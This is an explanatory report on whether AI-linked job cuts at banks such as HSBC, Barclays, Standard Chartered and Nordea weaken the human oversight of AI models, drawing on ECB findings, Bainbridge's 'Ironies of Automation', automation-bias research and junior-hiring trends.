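# Bank job cuts from AI and the supply of people able to oversee it

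## How banks oversee AI, and why job cuts might weaken it

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments, review contracts and help staff who deal with customers. More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision already use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a European Central Bank (ECB) representative on the board that supervises those banks. Some of this AI does work that employees used to do, and many banks expect to employ fewer people as a result. These job cuts might also remove the people who can tell when an AI system is wrong, stop it and do its work by hand.

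An overseer is a bank employee whose job includes checking, challenging, overriding or stopping an AI system. A supervisor is a public authority, such as the ECB or the US Federal Reserve, that oversees banks. Many overseers work in the back and middle office, the parts of a bank that process transactions and control risk and compliance, and few of them have "AI" in their job title.

### The three lines of defence

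Banks divide the control of risk among three groups, which the industry calls the three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that makes the loan or handles the payment. It owns the risk and, according to Dash (2025), a former executive director of the Reserve Bank of India, is also ultimately responsible for policies, processes and controls. The second line is risk management and compliance, which set limits and question what the business unit does. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of whether the other two do their jobs. The Basel Committee, the Bank of England and the European Banking Authority all expect banks to organise themselves this way, according to the trade guide *How to modernise the three lines of defence in financial services*.

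Banks have mostly fitted AI into this structure without changing it. They already had model risk management, the rules and staff by which a bank tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on. Its central element is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to have a model changed. Between May and August 2025, ECB staff met 13 banks from nine countries that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported that most had added AI to their existing risk frameworks, and about half had created a dedicated policy or committee. It also said that oversight by the second and third lines may need further development. These findings rest on the banks' own accounts, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks. Machado said more broadly that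 supervisors keep finding responsibility for AI split across IT, data science, business lines and control functions, with no clear account of who is responsible for what.

### One credit model, from approval to shutdown

Suppose a bank wants an AI model to score applications for small personal loans. The model is trained on records of which past borrowers repaid, and it estimates the probability that each new applicant will default. Overseeing it requires knowledge of the model, of lending, and of the bank's computer systems, and the balance among the three changes as the work proceeds.

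Oversight starts with approving the model, when the lending unit sets out what the model is for, which customers it covers and what a mistake would cost. The slides for the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) describe an emerging practice in which some first-line and second-line staff can veto AI uses. To use a veto well, a person has to know lending well enough to compare the cost of a wrong approval with that of a wrong refusal, and to identify borrowers who are too unusual to judge by any score.

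People who did not build the model then validate it by testing it for weaknesses. They run it on loans it has never seen, compare predicted with actual defaults, and look at which inputs drive the score. Most of this is statistics, but some of it can require lending experience. For example, a validator might find that years at the same address predict repayment very well, and it may take a former loan officer to point out that branches stopped filling in that field properly some years ago. Machado lists four groups who have to understand a model for a bank to control it. Decision-makers must know what drives its outputs, risk managers must be able to challenge them, auditors must be able to review them independently, and senior managers must be able to take responsibility for their use.

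Releasing a model mainly requires knowledge of the bank's systems, such as which database supplies the income figures and which other programs use the score. KPMG's *How AI is Changing Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks keep a register of model versions, try each new version on a small part of the traffic, sort changes into material and immaterial ones, and set the criteria for rolling a version back. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after release, so the version the validators approved stays in use until staff change it.

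Banks then monitor the model for years. Failures in credit models tend to be hard to notice at first, because a loan granted in January may not default until the following year. The overseer therefore has to work from early signs, such as a change in who applies or a drop in approvals in one region. A dashboard can show the drop, but it takes someone who knows the business to judge whether it reflects a recession, a broken data feed or a new advertising campaign.

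A loan officer who overrides the score must be able to form an opinion from the file alone. Strictly, "human-in-the-loop" means that a person approves every decision the AI makes, and "human-on-the-loop" means that the AI acts alone and a person steps in periodically or when alerted. Banks use the first term loosely. In the ECB's sample, AI generally supported human credit decisions, although some small retail loans went through automatically. At some banks, the human in the loop only explained decisions to customers who asked, and so could not catch an error before it took effect.

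Shutdown is the last step, and banks seem least ready for it. Someone needs the power to switch the model off. To keep the service running, the bank then needs enough staff who can judge loan applications by hand and know how to enter the results into systems designed to receive a score. The 13 banks mostly lacked explicit fallback procedures for AI failures and relied on their general model controls. Many still ran older scoring tools beside the AI, which may give them an alternative for now, though the ECB's wording suggests that some of these tools will stay only for an initial period.

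Banks can recruit people who understand models from universities and technology firms. The other two kinds of knowledge, of the task and of the bank's own systems, mostly come from having done the work there. Cuts to the back and middle office would therefore reduce the knowledge that banks have most trouble replacing through hiring.

### The worry as a chain of five claims

The concern about job cuts is really several claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

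1. Staff numbers fall because of AI, and not because of a merger, a weak market or a move to a cheaper city.
2. The people who leave, or whom banks never hire, include present or future overseers.
3. The overseers who remain lose practice.
4. Oversight gets worse as a result.
5. Losses or harm follow.

Payroll records and banks' stated reasons for cuts can help test the claim that AI is reducing bank jobs. Job titles and hiring by grade can show whether the lost jobs include those of overseers. A bank could check whether its staff are out of practice by asking them to do the task with the software off. It could test the quality of oversight by planting errors in the AI's output and counting how many its overseers catch. Harm from weaker oversight should eventually show up in losses, fines and wronged customers, though a bad year for lending produces those too. Public evidence is thinnest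 on the quality of oversight, because outsiders see the errors that overseers miss but rarely the ones they catch. The ECB says the effectiveness of banks' new AI committees and units "is yet to be measured".

A chain of claims like this is less likely to be true than it sounds when told as a story. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a one in three chance of being true. But oversight could also weaken at a bank that dismisses nobody, through deskilling, which is the loss of a skill because a machine has taken over the work that kept it in practice.

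### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, linked automation to lost practice and worse oversight. Her argument concerned industrial plants, with additional examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

She began with an engineer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates everything he can. He leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that he may have done little to support. The operator must still monitor the automatic system and, when it is not working, take over or call someone who can.

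Taking over a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. Because operators take over when something has gone wrong, they need to be more skilled than average, but lack of practice has left them less skilled.

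Knowledge of the process also decays. People recall what they use often, and they build working knowledge by acting and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. People who worry about junior hiring in banks have the same concern.

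Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now, and this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Laboratory studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring therefore has to rely on an automatic alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

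The most serious irony in Bainbridge's account is that the firm installed the computer because it makes the decision better than the operator, but now gives the operator what she called "an impossible task", confirming that its decisions are good. He cannot follow its calculations in real time, so he can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. He has little basis for doing so if human judgement was too weak for the decision in the first place.

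She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, which can teach general strategies but cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She also observed that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the largest investment in training. A bank that cuts its overseers because the AI has run well for three years would be doing the opposite. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are more pessimistic and apply the idea of irony to the standard remedies themselves, which are training, procedures, design and more automation.

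Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of her own, and some of it concerns hand control, which has no counterpart in judging a loan. The parts about memory, feedback and attention seem more applicable to banks, and researchers have since begun to measure such losses in office work. Bainbridge also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A validator may have several weeks to examine a credit model, while an employee deciding whether to halt a payment system may have only minutes. Her argument is therefore strongest for monitoring, override and shutdown, and rather weak for validation.

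### Automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Psychologists later named two of the difficulties Bainbridge described. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when the person has correct information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, as when a loan officer approves an application with an obvious flaw because the score is good. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst lets through a strange payment that the software failed to flag.

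In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert telling them to shut off an engine. All of them did, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. This bias toward trusting automation tends to grow as the system gets more reliable, because people who go a long time without seeing a mistake come to think checking is wasted effort. Both experts and novices show the bias.

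The out-of-the-loop problem is that a person who has only been watching a task performs worse when they have to step in than someone who was doing it all along. Their skills have faded and they have lost track of the situation. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers worked with a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when controllers handled the traffic manually.

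Even a skilled and well-staffed team can approve a bad AI output because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. If a bank misses an AI error after cutting jobs, the cuts may therefore have had nothing to do with it. To tell whether they contributed, one would need to know how often the team missed such errors before the cuts.

### The case that AI improves oversight

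Many banks expect AI to improve oversight instead, with good reason. Much of the work that AI removes was never useful oversight. An investigator who spends the day closing false fraud alerts has little attention left for real ones. Banks told the ECB that AI had made fraud detection more accurate, with fewer false alarms and lower losses. Singh and colleagues report that banks using AI in credit scoring saw better risk assessment and lower default rates. If that is right, fewer people could oversee the same business better, because they would spend their time on the cases that need judgement. The evidence is weaker because the banks supplied it, and Singh and colleagues add that banks find it hard to put a financial figure on the benefits.

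On this view, AI should be compared fairly with the people it replaces, who also make mistakes and get tired, and two of whom may treat the same applicant differently. A fixed model treats the same inputs the same way every time, which makes its errors easier to find and to correct once for all customers. Keeping the people and refusing the AI also carries risks. The June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, noted that a bank without AI may be less able to manage risks such as fraud. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, welcomed this point in its response, GFMA (2026). The final text, released in October, kept the point, and PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reported that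 it listed a weaker ability to detect cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI.

AI can also do part of the checking. The consultancy Deloitte expects the first line to move from mainly human oversight towards continuous monitoring and controls built into the software. Consultancies sell such systems, but Bainbridge also saw a need for automatic monitoring, because she concluded that people cannot watch for rare faults and that alarms must do it instead. She cited a study in which pilots planned more during an aircraft emergency when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. However, they planned less deeply under autopilot when the problem was in the environment outside the aircraft, so the benefit depends on what the machine is handling.

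For some harms the number of overseers may hardly matter. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, consider agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. They adapt the formula that banks use for expected credit losses and write the expected harm from one agent as

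expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius,

where the blast radius is how much the action can reach. They then prove that when harm is irreversible, detecting it afterwards cannot take the place of preventing it. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A bank that really made a competent person approve each such action in advance would have stepped outside that assumption. Where the assumption holds, more reviewers would not help, and the bank would do better to deny the agent the dangerous power.

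The two sides disagree mostly about the value of routine work. An efficiency manager sees ordinary cases as a waste of an expert's time, while Bainbridge sees them as the way the expert learned what an ordinary case looks like, and argues that removing the easy parts of a task can make the hard parts harder. Both may be right about the same bank at different times. In the first years after a bank automates, its overseers still have the skills they gained by doing the work by hand, along with better tools and fewer dull cases. Results from those years will tend to favour the optimists even if the worry is correct, because the loss of skill appears only when people who never did the work take over the checking.

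### Shortages of heads, skill, time and authority

"Too few overseers" can describe four different conditions, and a bank that mistakes one for another will spend money on the wrong cure.

| What is short | How a bank would notice | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Alerts and model reviews pile up | More staff, or fewer AI uses to oversee |
| Skill | Reviews finish on schedule but miss planted errors | Regular work by hand, simulations, junior hiring years ahead |
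| Time | Staff catch errors in an unhurried test and miss them in daily work | Smaller caseloads, slower processes, automatic stops |
| Authority | Staff report an error and the system keeps running | Veto rights and one named owner for each system |

Job cuts immediately reduce the number of staff, and soon reduce the time they have for each alert if the volume of alerts stays the same. Skill declines more slowly but is the hardest to restore. A bank can fill a vacancy in months, but it cannot hire someone with ten years' experience of its own systems. Authority depends much less on staff numbers. Where ownership is as fragmented as Machado describes, a larger team might spot more faults but would still lack the authority to stop the model.

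Research on automation bias gives another reason not to judge oversight by staff numbers alone. In a study of pilots, having a second crew member in the cockpit made no difference to the bias, but in other work people showed less of it when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. No staffing level is enough for failures that unfold within seconds. Bainbridge advised using a reliable automatic response for those, and not building the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

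## The job cuts of 2025 and 2026 and how far AI explains them

The first evidence on whether AI is reducing bank staff comes from the banks themselves, and four plans drew most of the attention in 2026. In March, China Daily's *HSBC ‘mulls deep job cuts from multiyear AI-fueled overhaul’* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that HSBC was weighing about 20,000 job cuts. Two months later, HSBC's chief executive, Georges Elhedery, said that generative AI would clearly "destroy" some jobs and create others, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. Standard Chartered, a London bank that focuses on Asia, told investors in Hong Kong that it planned to cut jobs as it used more AI, according to AJ Bell's *StanChart to axe jobs amid greater AI usage*. Nordea, a Nordic bank with about 30,000 staff, planned to cut 1,500 jobs, according to Computer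 Weekly's *Nordea to slash 1,500 jobs as AI impact grows*. Barclays planned to cut 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-fuelled push to lower costs*.

| Bank and date | Jobs and share of staff | Functions | The bank's wording on AI | Gone or planned | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, 19 March 2026 | About 20,000, or 10% | Middle and back office, chiefly in global service centres | AI will "destroy" certain jobs and create others | Under consideration | China Daily, The Business Times |
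| Nordea, by May 2026 | 1,500 in two years, or 5% | No breakdown reported | Expects fewer staff through Nordic scale, "the impact of AI and process optimisation" | Planned, subject to union talks | Computer Weekly |
| Standard Chartered, 19 May 2026 | At least 7,800 by 2030, more than 15% of corporate-function roles | Corporate functions | Automation, analytics and AI will "streamline processes" | Planned | AJ Bell |
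| Barclays, 22 October 2026 | 5,000 during 2026, or 5% | About 60% in support functions, including developers | AI is "the icing on the cake, not the cake" | About 1,000 gone by June, the rest due by the end of December | The Straits Times |

Together the four plans cover about 34,300 jobs. More than half are at HSBC, whose assessment was at an early stage, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* nevertheless said in May that HSBC "has committed to cutting" around 20,000 jobs. By mid-2026 only about 1,000 of the jobs in the four plans had clearly gone, all at Barclays.

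HSBC was already shrinking, apparently for reasons other than AI. The Hong Kong news report *滙控香港年半大減逾千人手 英國減幅更達10%* (星島頭條, 2026) showed that the bank's headcount fell by 5,143 in the eighteen months to June 2026, and linked the fall to Elhedery's drive to simplify the bank and cut costs. About half of the fall came in 2025, before the Bloomberg report. Scottish Financial News' *HSBC considers 20,000 job cuts as Elhedery bets on AI* gave a timeline of three to five years for the larger plan.

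Standard Chartered gave its planned job cuts only as a percentage. Bloomberg applied it to the 52,271 people the bank had in back-office operations at the end of 2025 and arrived at 7,800 jobs. A Reuters calculation in The Standard's *StanChart targets higher return to reduce more than 7000 roles by 2030* came to more than 7,000. Bill Winters, the chief executive, was unusually direct about the reason. Retail Banker International quoted him on "job role reductions in favour of the machines", which he said were not cost-cutting and in some cases replaced "lower-value human capital" with financial and investment capital. He later complained that people had taken his comments out of context, according to Morningstar's *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"*. The Business Times' *What the furore over ‘lower-value human capital’ reveals about AI* observed that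 most bank executives have been careful to present cuts as part of broader efficiency drives. It also reported that Wall Street cut more than 10,000 jobs in 2025, the most since 2016.

Barclays' chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, credited older technology with most of the bank's efficiency gains. LBC's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs this year* quotes him at length, saying that modernising platforms, harmonising systems and simplifying processes was "driving the bulk of the efficiency gains" so far, and that AI needs this infrastructure before it can deliver benefits. London Loves Business' *Barclays and NatWest layoffs mark AI's first clear grip on banking headcount*, a partly promotional article, reported that he had credited AI with the bulk of the gains. Claims about AI and jobs can change this much within days of an earnings call, so it is worth checking a bank's own words before counting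 its cuts as AI cuts.

The announcements of late October and November were smaller. NatWest had 1,400 fewer staff than at the start of the year, 1,000 of them lost in the third quarter. About a quarter of the reduction came from selling a consultancy business, and its chief executive, Paul Thwaite, said that "no single change" explained the numbers. HSBC told finance staff in India that it would move their work out of Hyderabad and Pune and concentrate it in cities including Chennai, Gurugram and Bangalore. Employees expected this to affect several hundred roles, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC reorganises India support roles, impacting hundreds of jobs*. HSBC offered help with relocation but no extra cash. Its statement mentioned "emerging technologies", though moving work between cities to save money is a much older practice.

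Many American banks have held back on hiring, which draws less attention than layoffs. In July, *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reported that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. In November, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις τράπεζες*, a Greek business report from newmoney, said that JPMorgan had given instructions to avoid hiring and that Goldman Sachs was limiting staff growth and making targeted layoffs.

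### Two forecasts and how analysts made them

Most of the large numbers in press coverage come from two forecasts. One is based on a survey of chief information and technology officers at banks, which Bloomberg Intelligence published in January 2025. The 93 respondents expected a net cut of 3% of their workforce on average, and nearly a quarter of them expected between 5% and 10%, according to Fortune's *Wall Street job losses may top 200,000 as AI replaces roles* (2025). Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that banks would cut up to 200,000 jobs worldwide within three to five years. If 200,000 jobs are 3% of the workforce, the total workforce is about 6.7 million.

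Technology chiefs should know what the software can do, but they usually don't decide how many people the compliance department keeps, and they have a professional interest in their own projects succeeding. Barclays is cutting 5% of its staff in a single year, which makes the respondents' average guess look modest. But Barclays attributes most of its gains to other technology, so its cuts don't show that the respondents underestimated AI.

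In the other forecast, Morgan Stanley analysts reviewed 35 large European lenders with about 2.12 million employees and estimated that staff numbers could fall by about 10%, or 212,000 jobs, by 2030. TechRepublic's *Morgan Stanley Warns* reports that the estimate covers branch closures as well as AI, though many headlines omit the closures. The analysts expected the largest effect in the back and middle office, including risk management and compliance, where they thought AI could bring efficiency gains of around 30%, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn AI advances could lead to 200,000 banking jobs being cut*.

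In May 2026 Morgan Stanley doubled the estimate to as much as 20%, or roughly 400,000 jobs. The Next Web attributed the change to more banks publicly committing to AI-led restructuring and to comments on earnings calls suggesting that productivity gains were arriving faster than expected. The forecast is therefore weak as independent evidence, because banks announce cuts, analysts raise their forecast in response, and reporters quote that forecast when the next bank announces cuts. The new figure also depends on banks turning productivity gains into job cuts at a rate that, as The Next Web pointed out, nobody has yet demonstrated across the sector.

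Morgan Stanley assumed that banks would shrink mainly through attrition, early retirement and managed exits over five years. To shrink by 20% that way, a bank would have to lose a little over 4% of its staff each year without replacing them. It would have less control over who leaves than in a round of redundancies. Early retirement appeals most to people with long service, who are the most likely to have done the work by hand before software took it over. A bank could therefore lose more of its overseers' knowledge through gradual cuts than through redundancies on the same scale.

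### Which of the jobs involve checking

Reports on the four plans give no count of the overseers among the affected jobs, so any estimate has to rely on descriptions of the affected functions. For Standard Chartered, these descriptions differ. AJ Bell, citing the bank's annual report, mentioned human resources, corporate affairs and supply chain management, which probably contain few overseers. The Miami Herald, citing the trade publication HCAmag, included risk and compliance. The wider description is more plausible, because the bank has only about 82,000 employees, and 52,271 of them are unlikely to work in just the three functions AJ Bell mentioned.

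HSBC's plan mainly concerns service centres, where much of the work is routine checking. The Straits Times reports that international banks use AI in their Indian hubs to check loan documents, reconcile accounts and write basic code. Reconciling accounts means comparing two records of the same transactions and explaining any difference, so it is a control. People who do it for years also learn which systems tend to produce wrong figures. HSBC may make deep cuts in its British wealth business too. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the bank would remove about half of the management and specialist positions there and 70% of the financial advisers, though newmoney described these cuts as still under consideration. If AI takes over part of the advice, some of those specialists would be well placed to check it.

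Barclays' finance director, Anna Cross, told investors that about 60% of the bank's restructuring related to support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive" (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*). Developers don't usually count as control staff, but they hold much of the knowledge of a bank's own systems needed to release or shut down a model.

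The most direct example of cuts to control work is at ING, although the evidence is second-hand. *هوش مصنوعی ناقوس حذف هزاران شغل مالی در اروپا را به صدا*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Kayhan citing the European Union agency Eurofound, reported that ING planned to cut about 1,250 jobs, up to 950 of them in the Netherlands. A considerable share of the jobs at risk were in financial control and anti-money-laundering work. Staff in these areas used to review documents at length, and ING wants AI systems to do more of the work. ABN AMRO, another Dutch bank, is also cutting staff.

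Alain Otaegui, a policy expert at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the European Union, told Bloomberg that the technology already exists to fully automate know-your-customer checks. Banks use these checks to establish who a customer is and where the money comes from. He added that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". His colleague Ruta Merkeviciute wanted people to check results at many points in a long chain of AI processes, not only at the end. A bank that followed her advice would need staff who understand the intermediate steps, and cuts to the middle office remove those staff.

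Automating a control task does not have to remove the person who makes the decision. In *The Banking Brief*, Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026) describe a Deutsche Bank AI tool that investigates alerts about suspicious trades. AI agents gather trading records, market data and messages, and write the commentary that leads to a decision. Another agent critically reviews the output several times before an analyst sees it, and the analyst then closes the alert or escalates it. The bank says the tool has reduced false alarms by 25%. Its head of compliance controls, John McGinn, said that even the efficiency gains were meant to make the team more effective. But the bank's analysts will get less of the routine practice that Bainbridge thought experts need.

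Banks are also recruiting people to control AI. Mentions of AI governance in their job postings rose by 394% in 2026 and mentions of responsible AI by 657%, according to PYMNTS's *Bank AI Job Postings Jump 49% as Agents Go to Work*. These increases may be from a very low base, and job postings don't show how many people banks hired. The recruits are also likely to know more about models than about the bank's own loans and systems, so they would not replace the knowledge lost when a bank cuts a reconciliation team.

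### How much of it is AI

The best-known evidence against AI reducing bank headcount comes from Evident, a company that ranks banks by their use of AI. In March 2026 its founders, Mousavizadeh and Ayles, reported that eight of the top ten banks in its index had kept or raised their headcount in 2025. Headcount at the top fifteen grew three times as fast as at the average bank, while it fell at the banks at the bottom of the ranking. The top ten also launched more than 40% of the agentic tools that the 50 ranked banks made public that year, so if AI were eliminating jobs quickly, one would expect the opposite pattern. *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) reported a similar pattern among companies in general.

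The comparison has weaknesses. Successful banks can afford both AI and more employees, so the growth may have little to do with the technology. Evident's ranking partly reflects how much AI talent a bank has, so a bank that recruits heavily is more likely to rank high. The figures are also for 2025, before most of the cuts in the table. Mousavizadeh said in October 2026 that the leading banks were still adding staff, but conceded that they were leaving some posts unfilled, according to newmoney's *JPMorgan*. Over the year to October, the 50 banks increased their AI enablement jobs, which help other employees use the tools, by 21% and cut their data engineering jobs by 3%. That fall does not fit Morgan Stanley's expectation that banks would hire data engineers, among others, as compliance officers and processors leave.

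We can infer little about oversight from a rising headcount. A bank could hire 2,000 engineers and client advisers, lose 1,500 people from operations and compliance, and still report a larger workforce.

J. P. Gownder of the research firm Forrester looked for the effect of AI in output per worker. He told Bloomberg that if AI were replacing large numbers of people, fewer workers would be creating more value and aggregate productivity would rise sharply, and "we haven't seen that." This is a good test of the claim that AI has already replaced workers on a large scale. It is a weaker test of claims about a few departments at a few banks, because changes there would hardly show up in national statistics, and it cannot test plans that run to 2030.

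Banks report that AI saves their staff time. CIBC, a Canadian bank, said its AI platform saved 1.2 million hours in one quarter, which Mousavizadeh and Ayles calculated as roughly two hours a week for each employee. BBVA reported three hours a week for the staff in its pilot, and JPMorgan reported four. In a 40-hour week, two to four hours is 5% to 10% of working time, about the same as the share of jobs that Barclays, Nordea and HSBC are cutting or considering cutting. But these are the banks' own estimates, and the savings are spread across many people. Ten employees who each save four hours a week free enough time for one full job, but the bank cannot remove any of the ten until it has reorganised the work among the others. Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain said in May that AI was still experimental and confined to narrow areas at most financial firms, so much of that reorganisation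 had probably not begun.

Even banks that are pleased with AI have trouble isolating its effect. Santander claimed €194 million of business value from its AI projects in the first nine months of 2026. Its finance chief, José García Cantera, admitted that it was hard to tell how much of the bank's results came from AI, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τράπεζες* (2026), a Greek account of CNBC's reporting.

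Some union leaders dispute the banks' explanation. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish finance workers' union Finansforbundet, said she could see no correlation between Nordea's cuts and what AI can do. Sharon Graham of the British union Unite accused Barclays of using the technology as an "excuse" to get rid of loyal staff. Angelo Di Cristo of UNI Global Union, by contrast, expected a "big, big wave of dismissals" in the coming years. Sebastien de Brouwer, deputy chief executive of the European Banking Federation, which represents employers, said predictions that half the workforce would become redundant did not match what was happening. He argued that labour shortages, an ageing population and strong unions may push European banks towards retraining. All of them have something to gain from their position. Unions are bargaining over the cuts, the federation has reason to calm the public,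 and a bank's chief executive may want investors to attribute to technology what is partly ordinary cost-cutting.

Other causes are easier to document. British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015. Barclays cut staff per branch by around 10% in a year, and better customer-facing technology reduced its call-centre volumes by 10%. It was also under pressure over costs after its half-year expenses disappointed investors. UBS is still cutting jobs after taking over Credit Suisse. Standard Chartered had just completed a programme that saved $1.5 billion a year, and its new plan came with a target of raising return on tangible equity, a measure of profit, from 11.9% in 2025 to more than 15% in 2028.

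Banks have also moved a great deal of work offshore over many years. Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan employ more people in India than anywhere else outside the United States, and HSBC's Indian service centres employ about 42,500 people. These banks moved routine work to cheaper places and are now automating part of it there. Together, the two changes may leave fewer people able to oversee the work, since a head office that sent its loan checks to India years ago may have few staff left who remember how to do them.

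AI probably explains a minority of the bank job cuts made so far. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Newsweek that it would be wrong to attribute all 5,000 Barclays cuts to AI, and the bank's own account supports him. AI matters more in banks' plans for job cuts over the rest of the decade, but those plans depend on what executives expect the software to do. The Business Times described HSBC's figure of 20,000 job cuts as resting on "an assumption" that AI will help the bank shrink its middle and back offices.

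The cause of job cuts affects the staff who remain. When a bank closes a branch because customers have stopped coming, most of the work disappears along with the jobs. But if AI takes over checking loan documents, the documents keep arriving, and someone has to judge whether the system handles them properly. A bank that cuts staff in anticipation of AI and then finds that the software does less than expected is in the worst position, because its remaining staff have to do the leftover work by hand as well as check the system.

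### Reversals at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Two firms have backed away from replacing customer service staff with AI, having misjudged how much of the work still needed people. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew redundancies it had linked to a voice bot, a program that answers customers' calls. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started hiring service staff again.

Commonwealth Bank has kept using AI since then. By March 2026 it was rebuilding whole processes around AI agents and moving employees to other work instead of cutting their jobs, according to Mousavizadeh and Ayles. In October it ranked fourth in Evident's index and was among the three banks that hired most for AI enablement.

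A firm that cancels redundancies before staff leave keeps people who know the work, but if it has to recruit again, it must train newcomers. That expense is manageable for call centres, where cutting too many staff also shows quickly because queues lengthen and customers complain within days. Control work, such as investigating suspicious payments, rarely gives such quick feedback. If a bank cut too many of the analysts who do this work, fewer alerts might reach a human, and the figures could look better for a year or more. Many of those analysts would have found other jobs by the time an examiner or a fraud case exposed the mistake.

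## Junior hiring at investment banks and the supply of future overseers

A bank may notice within a year or two that it has dismissed too many experienced checkers, but it may take a decade to notice that it hired too few trainees, because trainees need about that long to become senior enough to check other people's work. Announced job cuts are a poor guide to the risk of hiring too few trainees because they leave out the graduates a bank never hired.

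Investment banks, which advise companies on takeovers and help them raise money, recruit a class of graduates each year as analysts and later promote some of them to review the work of newer classes. As AI takes over part of the analysts' work, those senior bankers have to oversee AI as well as people.

### What analysts learn from routine work

A company that wants to buy a rival may ask a bank what the rival is worth. An analyst, often in her first job, does most of the groundwork. She builds a spreadsheet model that projects the rival's revenue, costs and cash over several years. She checks the inputs against contracts, loan agreements and audited accounts. She also reconciles figures that should match but don't, such as when two reports give different revenue for the same year because one uses a financial year ending in March.

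A junior banker learns from building models which inputs affect the answer most. A common way to value a business with steady growth is to divide next year's cash flow by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a cash flow of £100 million, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 3%, the business is worth £2 billion. With growth of 4%, it is worth £2.5 billion. After building dozens of these models, she will check the growth rate first in a valuation produced by an AI system, because she has seen one extra percentage point raise the value by a quarter. She also learns where companies tend to put bad news by checking documents, and which differences between figures are harmless by reconciling them.

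In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) writes that filling in financial models and verifying documents are largely standard procedures. Turning the results into advice, he says, takes judgement to choose a suitable model, notice oddities that the procedures miss and change the method when something unforeseen happens. Economists call this tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people find hard to write down. Ide argues that juniors acquire it by doing routine tasks beside an expert and seeing what the expert does with the results.

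The evidence for this comes mostly from other professions. Ide cites research on software engineers at a large American company, where younger engineers received more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced colleagues. That supports learning beside experts, but it doesn't show that the routine tasks themselves are necessary. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each field a number between 0 and 1 for the balance of theory and practice in its expertise. Valuing companies probably depends heavily on practice, but analysts learn little from realigning logos on slides, so a bank that automated only the formatting would lose very little training.

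### The claim that banks are cutting junior classes by two-thirds

In June 2026 Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, said that banks were cutting junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds. *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (Short, 2026) also reports his estimate that banks find about 62% of their AI talent in those classes. Patnaik expected graduate intakes to shrink but not to disappear. He called banking "an apprenticeship business" and said that "senior judgment cannot be manufactured laterally", meaning that banks can't simply hire it from elsewhere.

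His figure comes from a consultancy that sells AI projects, and Short's article doesn't list the banks or give a starting year or an average. "As much as" describes the largest cut, so a typical one could be far smaller.

Bank of America is the only bank whose own hiring numbers appear in the article. It was taking on 2,000 summer interns and another 2,000 full-time recruits across eight lines of business. These numbers cover much more than investment banking, and without earlier years they can't show a trend. But if the bank had cut full-time recruiting by two-thirds to reach 2,000, it would have been hiring about 6,000 before, which seems unlikely. The bank also wanted to keep its total headcount flat.

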